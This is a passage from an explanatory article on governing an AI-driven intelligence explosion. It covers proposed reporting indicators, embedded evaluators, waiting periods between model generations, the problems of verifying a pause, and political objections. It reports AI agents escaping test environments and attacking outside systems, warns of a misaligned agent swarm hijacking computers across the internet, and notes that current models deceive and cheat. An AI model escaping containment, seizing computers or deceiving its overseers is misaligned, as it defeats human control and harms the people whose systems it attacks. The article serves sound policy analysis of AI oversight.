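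Chan and colleagues caution that none of this is certain. AI might become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time. New technologies would still need experiments, supply chains and permits. If the newest capabilities spread quickly to other companies and countries, that could help preserve checks on power, but it would also make dangerous abilities more widely available.

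### What they want governments to do

The paper sets three priorities for policymakers: find out how much of AI research is automated, develop ways to steer and limit an intelligence explosion, and prepare society to adapt to one. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare before an explosion starts, because it would move faster than normal lawmaking.

Companies use their newest AI systems internally before releasing them, so AI could take over much of a company's research without outsiders noticing. Oversight therefore has to start with finding out whether this is happening. Current reporting laws either don't properly cover this internal use or don't specify what companies must measure. The paper proposes that companies report standard indicators to governments and outside auditors.

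| What the indicators would help to establish | What companies would report |
|---|---|
| How likely an explosion is | How far compute, data, hard-to-automate tasks and slow processes hold back progress; how spending divides between staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers |
| Whether one has begun | The share of research contributions that AI produces; how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving |
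| Whether people are keeping control | How the company decides to use a system more widely inside; where AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions; how people oversee it; incidents involving internal systems |

The spending figures would be among the most useful, because researchers have had to guess how much of past progress came from people and how much from chips, and their estimates of r vary widely as a result. A regulator could also see the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report, without publishing it.

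Chan and colleagues also consider having outside evaluators work inside AI companies. They compare these evaluators to staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks.

Governments could steer or limit an explosion by requiring adequate monitoring before a company expands its automated research, or by capping how much capabilities may rise in a given period. They could also make data centres prepare to stop particular research workloads, and require companies to run some tests on networks with no outside connection. The paper suggests that countries share information about incidents, negotiate agreements and run war games with each other. It also warns that a government could abuse the power to slow research by slowing every company except a favoured one.

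Preparing society means making institutions faster, writing emergency plans, and building defences that take years to complete. The proposals include medical countermeasures against AI-designed pathogens, legal limits on how governments use AI, and access to AI for citizens who want to document and contest its unlawful use.

### Calls to slow down

In its June essay, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause frontier AI development. It expects that it would do so itself if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Fortune overstated this position when it reported that the company was urging an industry-wide pause. Anthropic's offer depends on a means of verification that doesn't yet exist, which the company promised to help build. Making the offer conditional fits its decision in February to drop its unconditional promise to stop.

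Employees of several AI companies made a similar request in July, in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, including chief executives and chief scientists, and more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It calls for "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026) but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company and said in a statement that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it (reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

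OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after security incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments and attacked outside systems, not after detecting an intelligence explosion. Sam Altman said that July's breach had forced the company to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare for new capabilities. A breach is easier to act on than a rising growth rate because everyone can see that something has gone wrong.

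In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must slow the improvement of their models now. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one in July's breach, but more capable, could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

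He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
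3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

Amodei thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so he thinks even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. His argument also implies that if models change quickly enough, what researchers learn from today's models may not apply to later, more dangerous ones, which is a reason to slow down repeatedly.

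### Why a pause is hard to verify

Anthropic says a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Each is hard to specify when the aim is to detect an accelerating loop.

A trigger for a slowdown needs a measurement that rivals will accept. Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold at a twofold acceleration, and the company said in August that it was below that threshold. After METR's report in November, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already, according to thezvi. If this is hard to settle for one company that has let in outside assessors, rival governments would probably find it even harder to agree.

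Deciding when to lift a pause is also hard. A fixed end date is simple to check but might come before the safety work is done. A safety standard is more relevant, but someone has to decide when a company has met it. The paused company would want to be cleared, while a competitor might want the pause to continue.

Countries would also have to know that the others had stopped. Satellite photographs can reveal a missile silo, which is a fixed structure with one purpose. They can also reveal a large data centre, but not whether its chips are serving customers or training a new model. Anthropic points out that the inputs to training are general-purpose and that the incentive to cheat is enormous, since whoever continues in secret could take the lead.

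Software progress makes a limit on chips harder to enforce over time. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a training run that needs 90,000 chips today would need 10,000 in two years to reach the same capability. Inspectors who counted chips would have to keep lowering the limit, and they might not notice a loop that improved only software, since it could run in existing buildings.

Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles, as evidence that verification can work for complex technologies. But it says such arrangements took decades to build, and that there won't be that much time with AI. Embedded evaluators could do some of the verification sooner, because someone inside a company can see how its chips are being used. They would be much less help with a secret project, or with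 a government that refused to let them in.

### The case against slowing down

The usual objection to a pause is that it gives the lead to the least careful developer. Axios describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing, whatever the others do, even if all would prefer that everyone slowed down. Anthropic accepts this argument against stopping alone. It says a pause by one company would change which company led but not create the wider deliberation it thinks is missing.

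The objection is strong against a long pause by one company, but much weaker against a pause that all the companies can verify. It also depends on how far ahead the careful company is, since a company with a large enough lead could delay briefly and stay ahead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei puts the leading American companies no more than a few months apart in most cases, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A delay of a year or two would therefore need China's agreement or some other way to hold China back. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei favours tight controls on the export of advanced chips to China.

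This makes China's agreement harder to get. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Beijing dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep China out of global AI governance. The plan asks China to slow down while restricting the chips it can buy, so this reading is not unreasonable.

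President Trump also rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed with the proposal too, according to The Indian Express. The US government has not rejected every form of oversight, though. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House's September accord with AI companies advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, and that the US and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents.

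Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported Amodei's call, but they may not have meant the same thing by it. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them could reduce misuse, but it would not slow the loop, because the models that speed up AI research do so inside the company.

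### What has happened since October

Anthropic took its first concrete steps to slow the loop in November. Amodei announced in his second essay, published on the 30th, that new frontier models would have to wait 14 days before helping to improve future ones. He also recommended a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Freedom Bunker reports that safety work is exempt, that an agency could extend the legal period, and that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor.

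The comparison is good because a waiting period sets a minimum generation time. Ord's proof then rules out a vertical asymptote, since infinitely many cycles could not fit into a finite time. Very fast growth would still be possible. If every generation doubled algorithmic efficiency and took no time beyond the wait, a 14-day rule would allow 26 doublings in a year, or a 67-million-fold gain. A 60-day rule would allow six doublings (64-fold), and a 90-day rule four (16-fold).

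Today's loop is much slower than that, so the 14-day wait will have a small effect for now. If a training run takes three months and each model has to help prepare the next run, the wait lengthens the cycle by about 15%. A wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by about 67% to 100%. Progress would not stop, because the previous model can continue doing research during the wait. The safety exemption could also be hard to police, because many results from a model's safety experiments would be just as useful for building a more capable model.

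Anthropic also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, so the delay differed in kind from OpenAI's pauses. It was also unilateral, and Anthropic had said in June that a unilateral pause would achieve much less than a coordinated one.

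The wider industry has not clearly slowed down. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, reports that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models, but had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November. Despite Hassabis's support for pacing, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

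Amodei now wants Congress to make some of these measures compulsory. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists his five proposals:

- risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally
- independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models
- embedded evaluators
- the waiting period
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances its models further

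Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that the plan relies on a regulator whom nobody has "aligned", and that large companies could shape the rules to shut out smaller ones. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the plan but doubts that it would constrain companies, since they could meet a requirement for risk reports without being candid in them. He also says that AI companies have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. In Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

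Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. thezvi asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company took part. The answer would show how much of his opposition depends on the difficulty of verifying a pause. Better inspection could overcome that difficulty but would not change the mind of someone who thinks careful development is already safe enough.
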